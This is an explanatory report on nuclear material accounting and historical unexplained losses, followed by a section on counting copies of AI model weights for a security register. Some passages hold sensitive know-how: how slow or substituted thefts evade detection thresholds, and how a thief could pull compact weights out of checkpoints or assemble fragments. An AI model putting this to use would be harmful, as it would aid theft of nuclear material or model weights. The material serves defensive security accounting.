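G is the loss the plant wants to detect, which can be at most five formula kilograms; m is the average test result when nothing is missing; and σ is the standard deviation of the test. With G = 5 kilograms, m = 0 and σ = 0.85 kilograms, the alarm goes off at 3.6 kilograms. If 5 kilograms are missing, the test result will exceed that threshold 95% of the time, and measurement error alone will almost never push it that high.

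If σ is 2 kilograms, the threshold drops to 1.7 kilograms. The test still catches 95% of 5-kilogram losses, but it also raises an alarm in about 20% of tests where nothing is missing. Poor measurements make a plant miss more thefts at the six-monthly inventory, whereas in process monitoring they cause more false alarms. These are hard for managers to overlook, which gives them a reason to improve the measurements. The guidance recommends keeping false alarms below 1% of tests.

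A plant can test for a loss without a full material balance by comparing the liquid level in a tank, the density of a solution, or the number of pellets from a press with the value it predicted. Some of these checks are easy to fool by substitution. For example, a worker who takes highly enriched uranium and replaces it with the same weight of natural uranium leaves the total weight unchanged. The NRC therefore expects plants either to control any material that could be substituted or to use a test that would reveal the swap.

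Plants must also investigate smaller discrepancies at each step if they exceed both three standard deviations and 25 grams. The NRC describes this as quality control, since it can reveal a faulty valve or scale before the fault hides a serious loss or is mistaken for one.

### Slow theft and trend tests

A patient thief can stay below every threshold described so far. Suppose a worker takes 50 grams a week from a step that the plant tests weekly. The test has a standard deviation of 100 grams, and the plant investigates only results above 300 grams, so each week's theft has less than a 1% chance of triggering an investigation. After six months the worker has 1.3 kilograms, far below the 6-kilogram threshold at the plant with 2,000 kilograms of active inventory.

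The plant can still find the theft by adding up the weekly results. After 60 weeks the worker has taken 3 kilograms. If the weekly errors are independent, the standard deviation of the 60-week total is √60 × 100 = 775 grams. The total loss is therefore almost four standard deviations from zero, even though no single week looked unusual. For this reason, Part 74 requires a trend analysis for every unit process. Page's test, one of the methods the NRC accepts, keeps a running total of the differences. In its usual form, it subtracts a small allowance each time, resets the total to zero if it goes negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit.

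A scale with a bias of 50 grams a week, or a waste stream that nobody measures, would produce the same trend as the thief. A trend test can show only that the differences are not random, so an investigator still has to find the cause.

The NRC's guidance treats a trend as significant for safeguards only if it also adds up to more than three formula kilograms. Plants therefore don't have to investigate every small bias fully, but a worker stealing small amounts could go on for over a year. The amounts in known smuggling cases are much smaller. Cavaluzzi and Gibbs report that most incidents of plutonium and highly enriched uranium theft in the IAEA's database for 1993 to 2007 involved less than 100 grams. They found no evidence that the accounting system at any of the sites had detected the loss before the material turned up elsewhere.

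### Resolving an alarm

An alarm can come from a process test, a can that is missing from its shelf or has a broken seal, or signs of material flowing where it shouldn't. The plant must then find the cause within the time set in its approved plan.

Suppose a process test indicates that 4 kilograms is missing. Staff first look for a clerical error, because that is the easiest explanation to check. Someone may have typed 14.2 kilograms for a batch that weighed 18.2. The NRC expects plants to finish this check within 24 hours. If staff find no clerical error, they compare the figures with the operators' logbooks and with earlier batches. They also look at the next production step, because a gain of 4 kilograms there would suggest somebody recorded a transfer wrongly.

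If that fails too, they narrow down when and where the loss could have happened and who was there. They also inform security, which steps up searches and surveillance. They stop the process if they can and remeasure whatever is still available. For unsealed material, all this should normally take no more than three working days. Speed matters because operators forget details and the process uses up material that staff would want to remeasure.

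Under Part 74, the plant may consider an alarm resolved if a clerical or computational error clearly caused it, if the plant finds another specific cause, or if it can substantiate that no material was lost. Under the NRC's guidance, staff can't attribute an alarm to random measurement error without remeasuring the material or processing it further. If they think someone emptied a missing can into the process and forgot to record it, they need independent evidence, such as a solution whose density matches what the can would have added. These rules are meant to make an unresolved alarm a good sign of a real loss. The guidance calls for an expected rate of fewer than one unresolved false alarm above five formula kilograms in ten inventory periods.

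When the estimated loss from a process test exceeds five formula kilograms, the plant must suspend the related processing until it finishes its planned checks, unless stopping would make the alarm harder to resolve. A continuous process may keep running for up to 24 hours while staff look for mistakes in the records.

Inventory differences go through a similar sequence, and the NRC recommends a stronger response as they grow:

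| Size of the difference | What the plant does |
|---|---|
| Above three standard errors and the fixed amount in grams | Checks for items left out or listed twice, bias, clerical errors and unlikely holdup estimates; compares the difference with past ones |
| Also unusual by the plant's own history | Compares it with process tests, item checks, trend analyses and earlier alarm investigations |
| Also between 5 and 10 formula kilograms | Reviews security records as well; holds the next inventory within two months, or as the NRC directs |
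| Also above 10 formula kilograms | Prepares for an immediate new inventory; remeasures a sample of items; asks customers what they measured in recent shipments |

Comparing the result with past periods accounts for effects the standard error leaves out, such as holdup that builds up and comes loose. Those periods should have had similar throughput and used the same equipment. Neighbouring periods are also linked, because the ending inventory of one is the beginning inventory of the next. If staff overestimate that inventory by a kilogram, the plant appears to gain a kilogram in the first period and lose a kilogram in the next.

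The plant judges whether a difference is unusual by how widely past differences varied, so years of poor measurement, or of irregular thefts that nobody noticed, would make a new loss look more ordinary.

If material really is missing, the plant has to establish how much. It returns anything misplaced, corrects the records and, where appropriate, changes its accounting system to prevent a recurrence. The NRC can also order a new inventory.

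### Reporting deadlines

Any licensee with one gram or more of fissile material must notify the NRC's operations centre within one hour of discovering a loss, a theft or an attempted theft. This deadline does not apply to inventory differences or to measured quantities discarded as waste. Without the exemption, plants would have to call after almost every inventory.

| Event | Deadline at a plant with a formula quantity |
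|---|---|
| Discovery of a loss, theft or attempted theft | One hour |
| Estimated abrupt loss of more than five formula kilograms | 24 hours, to say that the plant has begun to resolve the alarm |
| Alarm still unresolved when its time limit expires | 24 hours, or the next scheduled workday after a weekend or holiday |
| Significant trend of losses | One week, with monthly progress reports (NRC guidance) |
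| Physical inventory | 45 days from its start, to calculate the difference, investigate if necessary and adjust the books |

The plant has one hour to report a theft of uranium after discovering it. A difference of 7 kilograms after an inventory doesn't count as discovery, and the plant has weeks to investigate it. The hour starts when the investigators establish that somebody stole the uranium.

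### Near-real-time accounting

Near-real-time accounting combines inventories with process monitoring. The operator calculates a material balance every few days, or even daily, without stopping the plant. The *Near Real Time Material Accountancy Technical Status Report* (1983) describes the method's two elements for reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The operator frequently measures the material in the process and statistically analyzes the resulting series of balances. Most of that material is in tanks, where the operator can measure it, but the plutonium inside the solvent extraction equipment, which does the separating, seemed impossible to measure directly.

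Cavaluzzi and Gibbs describe an early NRC study of two licensed fuel plants in which the method would have detected losses within days, instead of the weeks spent waiting for an inventory, and usually traced them to a small part of the process. In a later simulation, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories added process monitoring to a model reprocessing plant and tested four ways of stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium. The system detected the two abrupt thefts and a slow one early in the run, but missed a slow one late in the run.

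Slow losses are hard to find at a large plant because so much plutonium passes through. *Status Report for Development of Advanced Process Monitoring Concepts for IAEA Safeguards* (Burr, DeMuth and colleagues, 2012) models a plant that processes 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year, or about 53 kilograms of plutonium a day. A 0.5% error in measuring that plutonium is 265 grams a day, so a sudden loss of 8 kilograms would be obvious, but the same loss spread over 90 days is only 89 grams a day. Adding up the daily balances helps if the errors are random, because the 90-day total would then have a standard deviation of about 2.5 kilograms. If the whole 0.5% is bias, the error grows to almost 24 kilograms, three times the loss, and calculating the balance more often doesn't reduce it.

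*A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring* (Frey, Bakel and colleagues) found a low chance of detecting an 8-kilogram loss at plants like Rokkasho in Japan, even with the most optimistic near-real-time methods in use. The chance is particularly low at the start of the process, where the figure for incoming plutonium comes from calculations of what happened to the fuel in the reactor.

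Other instruments can improve the odds. If accounting and process monitoring are independent, Burr and colleagues note, the chance that at least one of them detects a loss is

P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)

If accounting has a 31% chance of detecting a loss and process monitoring has a 50% chance, the combined chance is 1 − 0.69 × 0.50, or about 66%. The formula does not hold if both use the same instruments, because one faulty sensor could distort both results. More tests also produce more false alarms. Twenty independent tests, each with a 1% false alarm rate, will produce at least one false alarm in about 18% of rounds. Burr and colleagues had not yet established the false alarm rate of their combined system. Much of the data useful to the IAEA also comes from the operator's own instruments. Operators have been reluctant to share commercially sensitive data, and inspectors need a way to check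 that nobody has altered it.

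## What did unexplained nuclear losses turn out to be?

Governments have blamed most large inventory differences on poor measurements, poor records and material stuck inside equipment. One very large loss was a leak. The theft in the table below never appeared in the accounting records. People still argue about a shortage at a Pennsylvania uranium plant 60 years after it was discovered.

| Case | Amount in question | Outcome | How long it took |
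|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan | 206 kg of plutonium | Mostly bookkeeping error | Built up over 25 years, recalculated within months |
| Tokai fuel plant, Japan | About 70 kg of plutonium | Hidden in equipment | About two years to clean out most of it |
| Cadarache fuel plant, France | Up to 39 kg of plutonium, against an estimate of 8 kg | Hidden in equipment | Found six years after production ended |
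| THORP, Britain | 160 kg of plutonium and 22 tonnes of uranium | Leak | About eight months |
| Luch institute, Russia | 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium | Theft | About five months, and then only by chance |
| US government stockpile | 2.4 tonnes of plutonium | Never fully resolved | Built up since 1944 |
| NUMEC, Pennsylvania | 93.8 kg of uranium-235 | Never resolved | Investigated from 1965 to the early 1980s |

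### Errors in the books

In January 2003, Japan's science ministry announced that the Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than it had recorded receiving since 1977, a gap of about 3% of the total. As at Rokkasho, the figure for incoming plutonium came from calculations. Within months the ministry had reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kilograms. More plutonium had gone into the waste than the plant had assumed, and some had decayed into another element, americium.

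The ministry reached the new figure by recalculating, without finding any plutonium. The remaining 59 kilograms was still more than seven times the IAEA's significant quantity. According to *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing and the Problems of Safeguarding*, federal reprocessing plants in the United States also could not accurately measure the weapons-usable material in spent fuel or waste, so their accounts were unlikely to reveal a diversion in time.

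The US government has a much larger gap in its own records. It made or acquired about 112 tonnes of plutonium between 1944 and 2009, and its cumulative inventory difference is 2.4 tonnes. For highly enriched uranium, the difference is 3.2 tonnes. Officials attribute most of this to inaccurate measurements, clerical errors, and material left in pipes, filters and waste. The early plants were built for speed, and nobody can now measure what they threw away.

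That explanation is plausible, but it is hard to prove for any particular shortage. When one plant was short more than 40 kilograms of plutonium in 1969, staff flushed and inspected all the vessels, sumps and catch basins but recovered less than a tenth of it. A thief who took 4 kilograms, enough for one bomb, would have added less than 0.2% to the national figure.

### Material hidden in equipment

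A second plant at Tokai made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium powder in gloveboxes, sealed cabinets that keep the dust away from workers. By 1994, about 70 kilograms of plutonium had settled inside the gloveboxes. The operator knew about this holdup from radiation measurements, but a 10% error in those measurements would be 7 kilograms, almost a significant quantity.

The operator stopped production and cleaned out the gloveboxes, and by late 1996 less than 10 kilograms remained. The operator had recovered some 60 kilograms and measured it properly, which ruled out theft of that material. This settled much more than the recalculation at the reprocessing plant had.

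A plant at Cadarache in southern France held more plutonium than its operator had estimated. The plant had stopped making plutonium fuel in 2003, and the operator estimated that 8 kilograms remained in the gloveboxes. In October 2009, France's nuclear safety authority announced that workers dismantling the plant had already recovered about 22 kilograms and that the total might reach 39. The authority halted the work, partly because too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction.

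The plutonium was still in the building, but the accounts had missed as much as 31 kilograms of it. If someone had stolen that amount over the same years, the estimate of what remained in the gloveboxes would not have revealed the theft.

### The leak at THORP

THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in north-west England, dissolved spent fuel in nitric acid and piped the liquid to tanks where staff measured it for the accounts. In spring 2005, the accounts showed much less uranium and plutonium in those tanks than the fuel should have contained. The shortage arose before the later stages of the plant, so staff did not have to search those. In April they put a camera into a sealed concrete cell and found about 83 cubic metres of the liquid on the floor. It contained roughly 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms (20 significant quantities) of plutonium.

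Britain's safety regulator concluded that a pipe had probably started to leak by August 2004 and had broken completely in January 2005. The pipe fed one of the measuring tanks, which hung from rods so that staff could weigh it. The tank's movement had gradually cracked the pipe. Instruments and samples from the cell had given earlier signs of a leak, but staff missed them. None of the liquid escaped from the building. The operator recovered it and paid a £500,000 fine.

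The accounts revealed the leak and its rough location, but only after about eight months. A few weeks before the discovery, officials had dismissed a published plutonium shortfall of 29.6 kilograms at Sellafield as ordinary measurement uncertainty. That figure covered the year to March 2004, before the leak is thought to have begun. Staff had to look inside the cell to be sure the 2005 shortage was real.

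### The theft at Luch

Between May and September 1992, Leonid Smirnov took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the Luch institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, where he was an engineer. He usually took 50 to 70 grams at a time.

The institute allowed its workers to write off about 3% of the uranium they processed as unavoidable loss. Smirnov worked carefully, lost less than that, and kept the difference. For example, a worker who processed a kilogram, lost 10 grams and recorded a loss of 30 could keep 20 grams, and the books would still balance.

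Police caught Smirnov by accident in October. He was at the Podolsk railway station, on his way to Moscow to look for a buyer, with acquaintances whom the police suspected of another theft. He received three years' probation.

His uranium was 90% enriched and totaled about 1.4 formula kilograms, which is below the level at which US guidance treats a trend of losses as significant for safeguards. The more basic problem was that the institute assumed its losses instead of measuring them. If a plant sets its waste figure to whatever balances the books, or uses a standard allowance, a low inventory difference can't show whether material was stolen.

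### NUMEC, a case nobody has resolved

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made reactor fuel at Apollo, Pennsylvania, mostly from uranium that belonged to the government. In 1965, when it was preparing to close out a large contract for a nuclear rocket, 61 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was missing, about 6% of the material in the contract. That November, the Atomic Energy Commission sent its own accountants to supervise a count of the whole plant.

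According to Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair*, the NUMEC plant's total shortage of uranium-235 since it opened was 178 kilograms. Known kinds of processing loss could explain about 84 kilograms. The other 93.8 kilograms, nearly four significant quantities, had no explanation.

The General Accounting Office (1967), which audited federal agencies for Congress, then examined the books. From the start of operations to the end of 1966, they showed

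21,750 received − 19,865 shipped − 1,625 in stock = 260 kilograms lost.

This was 1.2% of everything the plant had received. NUMEC's records of movements inside the plant were so incomplete that neither the company nor the auditors could tie the losses to a particular job, process area or period. The accounts at THORP had narrowed the search to one part of the plant, but investigators at Apollo had only a total for the whole site and about eight years in which the uranium could have disappeared.

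The Commission's policy was partly to blame. In 1955 the Commission had decided that companies would look after nuclear material without detailed accounting rules, because they had to pay for what they lost and thieves faced severe penalties. NUMEC did pay, but the Commission valued the uranium at about $12,000 a kilogram, which is very little to a government that wants a bomb. The payment also settled NUMEC's debt even though no one had found the uranium.

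Commission staff admitted in February 1966 that their system relied on honesty and might not reveal a deliberate, systematic diversion. They had no evidence of a diversion but could not rule one out. In May, the Commission abandoned the 1955 policy. In January 1967, it approved rules requiring certain companies to write down their accounting procedures and take a physical inventory at least once a year.

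Suspicion fell on Israel, which had business ties with NUMEC and its president, Zalman Shapiro. The FBI interviewed Shapiro in June 1966 about whether he should register as a foreign agent, but did not ask him about the missing uranium. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a senior CIA official told the NRC at a February 1976 briefing that the CIA believed the uranium had ended up in Israel.

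The most striking evidence is a report that the CIA found traces of uranium enriched to 97.7% near Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona. According to Mattson, only one American plant enriched uranium to that level, and only for naval fuel, which NUMEC processed. In 1980, a former NUMEC employee told the FBI that he had seen armed strangers loading what appeared to be canisters of uranium onto a truck one night in 1965.

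The CIA has never released the laboratory results, and the employee spoke 15 years after the event. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported that investigators had found no meaningful correlation between the traces and NUMEC's uranium, which Mattson disputes. NUMEC attributed the shortage to processing losses. The government never charged Shapiro, who died in 2016. Thomas (2017), in *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago*, suggests the uranium may be in a nearby waste dump, and that excavating the dump may be the only way to find out.

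Later figures are also inconclusive. The total shortage reached 269 kilograms within three years of the 1965 count, so the plant kept losing uranium while the government was watching it closely, which is consistent with a badly run process. But the NRC expected 337 kilograms to remain unaccounted for after the plant was decommissioned, so most of the missing uranium was probably not in the equipment, unlike the plutonium at Cadarache. It could still have gone out with the waste.

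Gilinsky, in *Sometimes major violations of nuclear security get ignored*, treats theft by Israel as a fact. Mattson calls the evidence strong but not incontrovertible, which seems fairer. A secret review for Congress in 1978 did not settle the question, and FAS's *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010) concluded that the review only highlighted the mystery. Better accounting might not have prevented a theft, but it could have shown which month and which part of the plant to investigate while witnesses still remembered.

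### Iran since June 2025

IAEA inspectors rely on seals, cameras, records and regular checks to show that material they measured earlier is still where they left it. The agency calls this unbroken evidence "continuity of knowledge". It lost that continuity in Iran in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites.

The IAEA's last account of Iran's enriched uranium was fairly good. Its inspectors visited one enrichment plant on 10 June and another on 11 June, and the attacks began on 13 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June. The agency had verified 432.9 kilograms and estimated the rest from Iran's information and the plants' past operation. At 60% enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant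 quantities.

On the day the attacks began, Iran's foreign minister wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The IAEA replied that Iran must declare any transfer from a safeguarded site, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran has not said what happened to the uranium. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. The two sides agreed in September on how inspections could resume, but Iran ended the agreement in November.

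The IAEA has a beginning inventory but no figures for additions, removals or ending inventory, so it can't calculate a difference. The uranium is not known to be missing. It could still be in storage or under rubble, or Iran could have moved it. In February 2026 the IAEA reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. Later that month the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

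The situation had not improved by late November 2026. Inspectors should normally verify material this close to weapons grade every month, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), but the only site they had inspected since the 2025 attacks was the Bushehr power station, most recently in September. Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, so inspections there provide no information about the 60% stock.

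On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran says that the attacks and threats of more have made normal inspections impossible, and that its enemies could use what inspectors learn to choose targets. This is a problem for any inspection system, because an attacker could use an accurate inventory to find the material.

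If inspectors return, they can measure whatever uranium Iran shows them and compare it with the 440.9 kilograms. If they find less, they will have to work out how much the bombing scattered or buried, how much Iran processed and how much it may have hidden. The longer inspectors are away, the harder it will be to check Iran's account.

The IAEA says it will not be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran has made. Iran stopped letting inspectors monitor its centrifuge production in February 2021 and had the agency's remaining surveillance equipment removed in June 2022. This affects the uranium account too, because centrifuges at an unknown site could have added to the stock. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attacks, but the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it holds any nuclear material.

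### Positive inventory control

At NUMEC and Cadarache, the authorities discovered years later how little they had learned from the accounts. *Comprehensive nuclear material accounting* (Siegel, Steinbruner and Gallagher, 2014), a University of Maryland study, proposed a more ambitious aim for accounting than periodic assurance that no state has diverted material. Under its "positive inventory control", national and international authorities would continuously account for the location and form of all designated material.

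An inspector who finds no sign of diversion may still be unable to say where each container is. Positive inventory control would require authorities to be able to locate every container at any time. Every plant would compile its book inventory daily and take physical inventories more often. Each container would have an identification number unique worldwide. The most sensitive material would sit in sealed "smart" containers that authorities could monitor continuously and query remotely. Each country would collect daily updates in a national database and share some of the data with other countries or an international body.

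The proposal also covers military material, most of which is outside international inspection. Siegel and colleagues estimated that the uncertainty in the world's nuclear inventories was equivalent to enough material for many thousands of weapons. They considered this tolerable when governments worried mainly about each other's large arsenals, but not when the theft of enough material for one bomb could cause a catastrophe.

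The study blamed the lack of progress more on institutional inertia and politics than on technology. This is convincing for sealed containers, but less so for powders and liquids. The study itself called for research into better measurements of material in process, and for a pilot project to show that continuous accounting of such material was feasible. A smart container would not have stopped Smirnov, who took uranium before anyone sealed it, and daily bookkeeping would not have revealed the dust in the gloveboxes at Cadarache. Daily records for each process area would have helped more at NUMEC, where they could have narrowed down where and when the uranium disappeared.

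Continuous monitoring also needs the owner's consent. Iran could have disconnected smart containers just as it had the IAEA's cameras removed. Inspectors would then have known where each container was when its signal stopped, but they would still have needed access to find out where it went next.

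## Where do copies of model weights exist, and what counts as one copy?

Positive inventory control would give every container of nuclear material its own number. To number copies of model weights, an AI developer first has to decide what counts as a copy. Weights are often split into pieces, stored in several formats, or held in the memory of machines that may restart within the hour. The hypothetical developer described below has either 46 or 1,354 copies of its model, depending on the definition.

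### Weights in training

Developers split a large model across many accelerators because no single chip has enough memory to train it. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reports training steps for a one-trillion-parameter model on 3,072 accelerators. Chips now have much more memory, and *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports a test run with 1.2 trillion parameters on only 512. Developers use more accelerators to finish training sooner, and *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) tests a way of splitting the weights on up to 12,288 accelerators.

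The number of complete copies in such a cluster depends on how the weights are divided among its accelerators. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how a team trained a family of open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. For most of that model's training, each accelerator kept a small share of the weights and fetched the rest from the others one layer at a time, so the whole cluster held one complete copy. In the last two stages, which used very long texts, it held four. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operations study of a cluster with 504 accelerators, describes a layout in which each group of ten servers shared one copy, so the 60 servers in use held six.

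The weights also change at every training step, which is one round of small adjustments. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 450,000 steps before its final stages, and each step overwrote the previous result. Listing all those versions would have little point, so a register can treat the running job as one entry and record a separate version each time the software saves one.

### Checkpoints

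Developers save checkpoints because hardware keeps failing. *BitSnap* (2025) cites eight crashes a day during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, and finds that developers typically save every few hundred steps. The 504-accelerator cluster saved 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 TB each in 55 days, or roughly 680 TB in total. Its stored data grew by about 510 TB over the same period, mainly because of checkpoint files, so the operators seem to have kept much of what they saved.

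Other teams delete more of their checkpoints. The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and usually kept one per 5,000 steps for later evaluation, or about 1,800 saves and 90 long-term checkpoints over 450,000 steps. A scheduled job also copied finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. Deleting an old checkpoint from the cluster to free up space does not delete the copy at Amazon.

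*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes a third arrangement, on the Aurora supercomputer. The software alternates between two full checkpoints, so a crash during a save cannot destroy the only good one. It also keeps smaller files that contain only the weights.

A checkpoint is larger than the weights because it also stores data that training needs to resume smoothly. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), a full checkpoint normally includes the 16-bit weights, a more precise 32-bit version of them, and two 32-bit running averages of past adjustments for every parameter. Together these take up seven times as much space as the 16-bit weights alone.

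| Data for a model with one trillion parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB |
| Weights at 8 bits | 1 | 1 TB |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB |
| Weights at 32 bits | 4 | 4 TB |
| Full checkpoint | 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 | 14 TB |

The ratio of full checkpoint size to weight size varies with the training method. On Aurora, it was eight. In *FlashNext-RL*, Yao and He (2026) saved full checkpoints of 923 GB for a model with 225 GB of exported weights, a ratio of about four. Their method keeps only one running average for most parameters.

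A thief does not need the extra data. *Orbax* (Gaffney, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's checkpointing software, which can load the weights without the running averages and lower the weights' precision in the same operation. Someone with access to a 14 TB checkpoint could therefore take only the 2 TB of weights, or reduce them to 4 bits and take 0.5 TB, one twenty-eighth of the checkpoint's size.

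Saving also leaves weights in places that no list of checkpoints includes. In Orbax, each machine writes its part of the checkpoint to a temporary location, and one machine then merges the records into a single index. If the job fails before the merge, most of the weights may be on disk even though the software does not recognise a complete checkpoint. On the 504-accelerator cluster, the weights passed through a buffer in each server's ordinary memory on their way to storage. Data from a previous session was sometimes still in memory when a job restarted.

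Yao and He wrote full checkpoints to a drive inside the training server because this was fast, and accepted that they would lose the checkpoint if someone replaced the server. For accounting purposes, the checkpoint would still exist on the removed server's drive, and somebody would have to erase it.

### Versions that share a step number

Engineers usually label checkpoints by training step, but different sets of weights can have the same step number. The K2-Horizon team returned its largest model to an earlier checkpoint 40 times during the main part of training, usually after a sudden jump in the model's error. One branch ran just past step 84,500 before the team abandoned it and resumed from around step 82,000. With a checkpoint saved every 250 steps, the abandoned branch and its replacement would each have produced one at step 84,500. The team also restarted the step counter for the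 second phase of training, which then passed 84,500 again, so three different sets of weights could have had that number.

The model's error was still above normal when that branch ended, but other abandoned branches failed only in their last few steps. Their earlier checkpoints would have been about as good as the ones that replaced them.

The final stages of K2-Horizon's training started from the average of four checkpoints saved 1,500 steps apart. That average is a new set of weights with four parents, so a register that allows only one parent per version could not record it correctly.

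### Evaluation and serving

Training and serving overlap in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the model's weights according to its scores. The attempts run on serving instances, which need the latest weights. Yao and He sent about 260 GB of new weights to six instances after every step, or about every 22 minutes. At that rate, each instance loads 64 new versions a day, and the six together load almost 390 copies.

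Most of these versions never reach a disk, so an inventory of storage systems would miss them. *ModelLess* (2026), which describes a system for running models on shared accelerators, notes that in this kind of training the only copies are in the instances that have already received them. A new instance therefore has to get the weights from a running one. If both are on the same server, the running instance writes a read-only snapshot into shared memory and the new one reads it. Otherwise, the weights travel over the network.

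An evaluation does not necessarily create another copy. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), one fleet of instances handles automated tests, the developer's internal use, customers' requests and reinforcement learning. Testers who send questions to that fleet never handle the weights, and outside testers can often use the same kind of interface as customers. Testing an older checkpoint or studying a model's internal workings does require a new copy on some machine. If a developer sends the weights to outside testers, a copy exists on machines the developer does not run, and the developer depends on the testers' records to know what happens to it.

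Serving a model to users creates more copies of its weights than any other activity. Each running instance needs a complete set of weights in its accelerators' memory, and a developer may run instances in several regions and with several cloud companies. Developers often keep another copy on the servers' local disks so that an instance can restart quickly.

These copies can be made from other copies instead of a master file. *FlashBoot* (2026) describes a system that loads the original checkpoint once, rearranges the weights for a particular set of machines and saves the result. Later servers either read that file or clone the weights from a running server. In one layout, each server copies from the one before it, so the tenth server's weights have passed through nine others.

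Cloning is also fast. Yao and He measured about 390 GB per second between two servers in the same cluster. At that rate, cloning 2 TB would take about five seconds.

Some copies are made without anyone deciding to make them. A backup system may copy the folder where a researcher saved a checkpoint. A storage snapshot preserves the state of a disk at a given moment, so a file deleted on Tuesday can survive in Monday's snapshot. When a program crashes, the operating system may write the program's memory, including any weights in it, to a file for engineers to examine.

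Engineers may also put weights on their own workstations for convenience, so RAND's security guidance recommends storing them on secure servers and not on local devices. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reprints a RAND list of ways to attack an AI developer, which includes targeting additional, less secure copies. A thief who finds such a copy can bypass the main security system.

### An illustrative count

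Suppose a developer has one model with a trillion parameters. It has kept 40 checkpoints and stores each 3 times. It has made 6 derived versions, such as fine-tuned and low-precision ones, and keeps each in 4 regions. It runs 600 serving instances, each with one copy in a disk cache and another in its accelerators' memory. Its evaluation teams have 10 more copies, 2 of them at an outside tester.

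| Group | Calculation | Physical copies | Distinct sets of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained checkpoints | 40 × 3 | 120 | 40 |
| Derived versions | 6 × 4 | 24 | 6 |
| Serving instances | 600 × 2 | 1,200 | no new ones |
| Evaluation copies | 10 | 10 | no new ones |
| Total | | 1,354 | 46 |

The serving instances and evaluation teams use sets of weights already in the first two rows, so they add nothing to the last column.

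Both totals are correct. The developer needs the figure of 46 to work out what a thief could have obtained, since an early checkpoint is much less useful than the finished model. It needs the 1,354 to know how many places it must protect, or how many copies it would have to delete to get rid of the model. Serving accounts for 89% of the physical copies, so an estimate based only on the checkpoint store would be far too low.

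Other definitions give different totals. If the developer counts only copies that would survive a power cut, it has 754, provided the evaluation copies are on disk. If it counts every accelerator that holds some of the weights, and each instance uses 16 accelerators, the serving fleet alone has 9,600. The totals also change during the day. If the developer shuts down 200 instances overnight, it loses 200 loaded copies but keeps their disk caches, so the physical count falls to 1,154.

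### A definition and its hard cases

A register needs separate terms for the two columns in the table. A version is a distinct set of weights. A copy is the data in one place that someone could use to run a version without further training. "One place" means one storage system, or the memory of one serving instance or training job. Under these definitions, the imaginary developer has 46 versions and 1,354 copies if each of its three stored sets of checkpoints is on a separate system.

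A fragment of a model's weights does not count as a copy, because nobody can run the model from a small part of them. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) puts the weight files of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, at about 1,560 GB. If the weights are divided evenly among 32 accelerators, each accelerator holds about 49 GB, and a server with eight accelerators holds a quarter of the model. The four servers together hold one copy, so the register can list them under one entry.

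Fragments still need some attention because a thief can collect them. Every instance of a version has the same numbers, so four different quarters make a complete model even if they come from four different instances. With the checkpoint format in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, each fragment includes its position in the full weights, so the thief would not have to work out how the pieces fit together. Fragments are more like plutonium in this respect, since a thief can also accumulate plutonium in small amounts. A sensible rule is to open a separate entry whenever a fragment leaves its group, for example when a technician sends a failed drive for repair.

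Checkpoints can also share parts. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves space by not rewriting layers that have barely changed, so a complete model may consist of layers from several saves. Yao and He stored each unchanging file once and linked it into every new checkpoint's folder. Counting folders will therefore overestimate how much data there is, and deleting one folder may remove very little of it. The register should record which files each copy uses, including those it shares with other copies.

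An encrypted file should count as a copy even without its key, because a thief who can't use the file now may steal the key later. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for accelerators to decrypt weights only inside the chip, and for large transfers between secure sites to go on encrypted drives. A developer that followed this standard but left encrypted files out of its register would record hardly any of its stored copies. The register entry for an encrypted file should identify its key, but the key itself should be kept in a separate system.

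A low-precision version has different numbers from the original, even though it behaves much the same. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) treats such releases as separate checkpoints, and a register should treat them as derived versions. They are easy to make, and the original developer need not be involved. Moonshot AI developed the one-trillion-parameter model Kimi K2, but the 4-bit version used in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) came from Red Hat, a software company. Red Hat left some parts at 16 bits, so the file is larger than the 0.5 TB in the table above.

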